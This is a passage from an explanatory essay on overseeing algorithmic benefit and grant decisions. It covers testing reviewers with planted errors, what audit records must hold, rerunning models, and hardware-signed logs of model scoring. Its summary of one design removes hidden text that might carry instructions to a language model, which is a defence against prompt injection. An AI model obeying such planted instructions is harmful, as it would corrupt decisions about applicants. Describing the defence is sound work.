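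### What helps reviewers

Independent evidence probably helps most. An official can discover that Pavel's recorded income is wrong by looking at a payslip or phoning him, but not by studying the score for longer. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should quote the relevant policy passage so that caseworkers can check it. They are still testing whether this improves accuracy, and the quotation would help only people with enough time to read it.

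Green reports that people can make better use of an algorithm if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. An official who has read Owen's bank statements and provisionally accepted his claim can compare that decision with a score of 87. This takes longer than starting from the score, so an office could reserve it for decisions that can do serious harm.

Time may matter more than better software. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a language model for Colorado's unemployment office that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Eight of the office's adjudicators, who decide claims, worked through 200 old cases, using the model in alternate weeks. Quality assurance staff and senior managers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

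All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds a draft, a difference that could easily be chance, and didn't measurably improve the drafts overall. It did seem to help the two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. In 56 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the ones the office had originally sent. They preferred the originals in 26 percent. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog to clear and saw all the relevant information in one place. They also knew they were being studied and may already have been better than average, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from having more time.

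Reviewers need the authority to override software, but that authority doesn't ensure they will use it well. Australia's aged care assessors could do little about a bad result because they couldn't override it. American judges often used their authority to override badly. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. This might prevent careless overrides, but Green says that researchers still need to test whether it does. The requirement could also encourage officials to accept the software's result, because accepting it needs no paperwork. Asking for a short reason whether officials accept or override the result would at least remove that incentive.

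### Proving that oversight works before using it

Green would make agencies prove that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software was. Decisions that need a lot of discretion would stay mainly or entirely with people, though a reliable algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion.

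If the agency wanted officials to make decisions with the help of an algorithm, it would have to run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the kind of officials who would use it. The agency could go ahead only if participants made better decisions with the algorithm and could oversee it as intended. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and approve or reject the plan. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used the algorithm.

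This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the software and can afford to test it. Colorado's trial also shows why testing is worthwhile. If the office had relied on the adjudicators' enthusiasm, or compared the model's drafts only with old ones, it would have concluded that the tool worked.

But such tests are hard to run. The same trial took experienced staff away from a backlog of real claims, and its calm conditions may have hidden how the tool would perform in a busy office. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that a legal requirement for effective oversight is difficult to turn into something an evaluator can measure. The difference between ordinary Americans and West Point cadets suggests that tests on the public can also mislead.

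Another objection is that Green's default favours existing human decisions, which nobody has to test in the same way. Caseworkers who got half of the difficult questions wrong are not obviously a safe alternative to a chatbot. An agency should therefore compare officials with the software, officials without it, and the software alone. It should also count the harm to applicants if testing delays a faster system.

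An agency could measure *c* and *f* directly by taking old cases whose correct outcome experts have agreed on, planting errors in some of them, and having officials review them all. If officials catch about 60 percent of the errors and wrongly override about 3 percent of correct results, roughly 90 faulty cases and 1,100 sound ones would be enough to measure *c* to within ten percentage points and *f* to within one. At 20 minutes a case, that would take only about 400 hours, ideally spread over many officials. The agency could then add a few planted cases to the normal workload each month, before any decision goes out, to see whether officials still catch the errors when they are busy.

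## What an audit trail has to record

To measure how often its officials catch planted errors, an office must store what the software produced, what the official saw and what the official then did. Claimants, reviewers and courts need much the same information about a single real decision.

### One refusal, field by field

In one version of Owen's case, an official refuses his rent claim after seeing a fraud score of 87. The table uses invented details to show what a useful record of that refusal would contain.

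| Field | Entry for Owen | Question it helps answer | What the office loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Monthly earnings from tax records, copied 1 March; three addresses from the housing register | Claimant: are the facts about me right? | A wrong figure stays hidden, and nobody knows which database to correct |
| Model version | Fraud model 4.2, in use since 12 January | Auditor: who else did this version score? | Nobody can rerun the case or find others with the same fault |
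| Output and threshold | 87; "high risk" above 80 | Reviewer: how close was it? | A score of 81 looks the same as one of 99 |
| What the official saw | Name, claim number, "87, high risk"; no documents opened | Court: did a person take a meaningful part? | The council can call the software decision support, and Owen can't show otherwise |
| What the official did | Refused after 11 seconds, no reason entered | Reviewer: did she weigh anything besides the score? | A careful refusal looks the same as a careless one |
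| Notice | Full text of the letter, posted 4 March | Tribunal: what did Owen know, and when did his time to object start? | The two sides argue about the deadline instead of the claim |
| Later override | 2 April: second official read customers' invoices and accepted the claim | Auditor: why are flags wrong? | The council pays Owen but learns nothing from his case |

Refusing one claim in eleven seconds doesn't prove that the official was careless, since some claims are simple. But if the log shows that she refused 200 claims that day in 37 minutes, the council will struggle to argue that she was meaningfully involved.

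The council has to record what actually happens. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that manuals and workflows are a poor substitute, because staff's daily work often differs from them. An instruction in a manual to read the bank statements is not evidence that anyone read Owen's.

### Running the decision again

To check a decision made by fixed rules, a reviewer needs the version of the program that made it and the data as they stood at the time. Anyone who reruns Marta's case with both should get 1,680 euros. An office can easily lose the original data by correcting a record in place. If someone changes Pavel's income from 1,700 to 1,070 euros in the only copy, a rerun will accept him and the original refusal will look inexplicable. The office should add the correction as a new entry and keep the old one.

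A learned model that is no longer being updated will also give the same score for the same inputs, apart from tiny rounding differences. The council has to keep the model file, the code that prepares the data, and the threshold. If it has only training records, it may have to rebuild the model from the original data and settings, and Cobbe and colleagues expect such records to allow only "some degree" of reconstruction. With a stored copy, a reviewer can also change one input and rerun the model. If Owen's score falls from 87 to 60 when the number of moves is changed from three to one, his moves counted heavily against him.

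Language models are harder to rerun because they usually choose each word partly at random. An office can remove most of this randomness, but answers may still vary with the hardware, and a company that hosts a model may update or retire it. The office therefore has to store the exact instructions and documents the model received, the model's version and settings, and above all the complete answer, because the office may not be able to reproduce it.

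Repeated runs are still useful, even though they don't reproduce the original recommendation. If the office gives a model the same claim 100 times and it recommends refusal 55 times, the reviewer can see that chance largely decided the original recommendation. If the model recommends refusal 99 times, the result is stable, though it may still be wrong.

### Records from purchase to investigation

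Even a perfect record of Owen's refusal wouldn't show whether the council should have used the model at all. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to make the whole process reviewable, and they divide it into four stages with twelve steps:

- commissioning: procurement, problem definition and impact assessment;
- model building: data collection, preparation of the data, training and testing;
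- decision-making: deployment, use and consequences;
- investigation: audit and disclosure.

In Owen's case, the model-building records might show that the council trained its model on claims that officials had suspected of fraud, whether or not anyone had proved it. In Idaho, the developers could use only 733 of the 3,512 records they started with. Even a complete file on a participant would not have shown that.

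The framework comes from English administrative law, under which officials must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a judge can often check this without understanding how a model works, by looking at the factors its designers chose, the data they trained it on and the inputs for the case. This helps when nobody can explain the score. But a relevant-looking factor such as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and the judge would also need test results to see that.

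When data pass through several organisations, an office also needs decision provenance, a record of where each item came from and where it went. Suppose a clerk at the hospital swaps the digits in Pavel's income, and the hospital sends the figure to a national register that supplies the benefit office. The benefit office's own record would correctly show that the register gave 1,700 euros. Provenance would let a reviewer trace the figure back to the clerk's mistake and forward to any other agency that received it.

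Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them. They don't want organisations to record everything, because reviewers could have too much material to work through. They leave the format to others.

### What a single record must preserve

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes such a format. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the result, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions that the reader must be able to answer:

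1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter unsettled?
3. What material did the decider use?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result *not* establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can anyone work out the decision again, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

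Question 7 is easy to overlook but would matter a great deal to Owen. The refusal doesn't establish that he committed fraud. If the record leaves that out, another agency may see "high risk, refused" in two years' time and treat him as a fraudster.

Brandes tested how much of this a computer can check by making 164 defective copies of three invented records, each copy with one fault. An existing format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113, including those with empty answers. Brandes designed the faults, so these numbers aren't a detection rate for real records, but they show that a file can have the correct form and contain almost nothing. Stricter checks caught every planted fault but passed a record that falsely described a split decision as unanimous. Detecting that kind of lie requires a second record that the decider didn't write.

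Another test record was accurate, but the decision it described was wrong. Software had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule for changes made after patients began to enrol, although the trial hadn't started. A reader could find the mistake by comparing the rule with the dates in the record. This is a good reason to keep full records of bad decisions, even though an office may prefer not to.

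Real records can be poor too. Brandes examined 25 public entries from an EU database in which online platforms must give reasons for removing or restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule, and one entry had the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts. A language model graded the entries and Brandes checked its grades, so the exact count is uncertain. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, colleagues changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

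However, the test for when to keep such a record can miss cases that need one. Brandes considers an ordinary event log enough if an agreed rule settles the matter mechanically. Marta's refusal appears to be such a case, so an office following this test could have kept too little to reveal the fault. Canada's exemption for programs that only calculate has the same weakness.

### Proof that the approved model ran

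A second record is less necessary if the office can't alter the first. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a research funder that uses a language model to help score proposals. The funder wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, while an auditor wants to know that the funder used the approved model on the proposal the applicant sent.

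The design relies on hashes, short codes calculated from files. Changing one letter in a file produces a different hash. The procedure has four steps:

1. Software hashes the original proposal, removes hidden text that might carry instructions to the model, notes anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
2. A protected area of a processor, which the computer's operator can't read, hashes the model, criteria and instructions, and signs the result. An outside verifier compares it with hashes of the approved versions that the funder registered publicly beforehand.
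3. The model scores the proposal inside the protected area, and the processor signs the score together with the hashes and a timestamp.
4. The signed bundle goes into a log in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion.

If the checks succeed, the auditor has strong evidence that the approved model and criteria processed this proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The auditor must still trust the chip manufacturer and whoever keeps the list of approved versions. This evidence is weaker than a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that the computation was correct without revealing the model, but Bicakci thinks such proofs currently require far too much computation for large language models.

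The signature doesn't show that the model is accurate, the criteria are fair or the training data are unbiased. If Pavel's office used this system, the processor would still certify a refusal based on an income of 1,700 euros. The funding panel makes the final decision outside the protected area, so the bundle can't show whether its members read the proposal or copied the score.

If a language model's score for the same proposal varies between runs, a funder could run it three times and log only the score it liked. The log would reveal a deleted entry, but not a run that the funder never entered. An independent body could reduce this risk by issuing one run number for each proposal and asking the funder to explain any extra runs.

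In benefits systems, the method suits fraud models better than eligibility rules, which the public should be able to read anyway. In the SyRI case, Dutch judges couldn't verify the state's description of its risk model. Signed bundles could have shown which model the state ran, but an independent reviewer would still have had to examine that model for discrimination.

### Logging duties in the EU and Canada

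The EU's AI Act will require logs for some benefit decisions. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists AI that grants or denies essential public benefits as high-risk, and the Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its release and watch how it operates in use, but the stated purposes don't include answering a claimant's questions.

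The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. An office running a benefit system could therefore argue that its logs comply even if they don't record what the official saw.

The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for organisations that use the system. British social security appeals take 35 weeks on average, so an office that kept logs for only six months could delete them about nine weeks before the result of an average appeal. A claimant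 could reasonably argue that six months doesn't suit the purpose of a system that refuses benefits.

The European Parliament and Council left the wording of these three articles unchanged in 2026, so the logging duties follow the postponed timetable for high-risk systems and apply to new benefit systems from 2 December 2027.

Canada's directive already requires departments to document automated decisions and keep the data traceable. The Government of Canada's 2024 draft would usefully extend these requirements. It would cover "assessments" as well as decisions, so it would include a score that only advises an official. It would require departments to keep every released version of their software, which the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required only for proprietary software. Departments would also have to document complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and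 use these records to correct problems.

An Australian department with that last duty would have had to record what assessors told it about people like Joan. But the draft doesn't expressly require a record of what an official saw before accepting a result, which is where automation bias would show. Finland has a separate duty to document rules in ordinary language, with a named approver, which lets a reviewer check the rule itself.

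### Whether minor decisions need less

Canada's duty to document decisions is the same at every impact level, although explanations and human involvement vary. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) similarly accepts lighter oversight where the risk is lower, but wants oversight "properly documented" in all cases.

The main argument against scaling records to harm is that nobody knows in advance which decisions people will contest. After a complaint, an office can write a fuller explanation from the record, but it can't recover what was on an official's screen if nobody recorded it. Suppose it makes a million decisions and keeps full records only for the 100,000 most serious. If people contest 5 percent of the rest, the office will face 45,000 disputes without a full record. The same fault can also affect many small decisions. The office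 could find everyone with Marta's problem only if it had stored wage dates even for people whose losses looked too small to matter.

Storage is a weak argument against keeping detailed records. If the fields in Owen's record take up 20 kilobytes, a million such records need 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Scanned documents at five megabytes a case would need five terabytes for a million cases, still a modest amount for a government. Storage becomes a serious cost mainly when systems log every technical event.

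Staff time is more expensive. Writing reasons for a million decisions, at two minutes each, would take officials about 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. Privacy is a problem even if storage is cheap. Owen's bank statements show where he shops and whom he pays, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that police or surveillance programmes may take an interest in records kept for review. Detailed logs are also a way of monitoring officials, some of whom may learn to leave a document open for five minutes without reading it.

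These costs come mostly from written reasons and raw documents, so an office can scale those to the stakes and keep the automatically logged fields for every decision. That should include approvals. People rarely contest them, but an auditor needs them to see whether the office treated similar claimants alike. For a small claim, the office could keep the figures it used and a hash of the bank statement, then delete the statement. If Owen later produced the file he had sent, the office could use the hash to confirm that it was the same one. Bicakci suggests something similar for grants, with lighter checks for small awards and full hardware signatures for large ones.

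An agency can also delete records of minor decisions sooner, but only once people can no longer contest them and it can no longer reclaim the money. Centrelink expected people like Renee to find payslips that were five or more years old. An agency that can reopen a payment after five years should have to keep its own record of that payment for at least as long.
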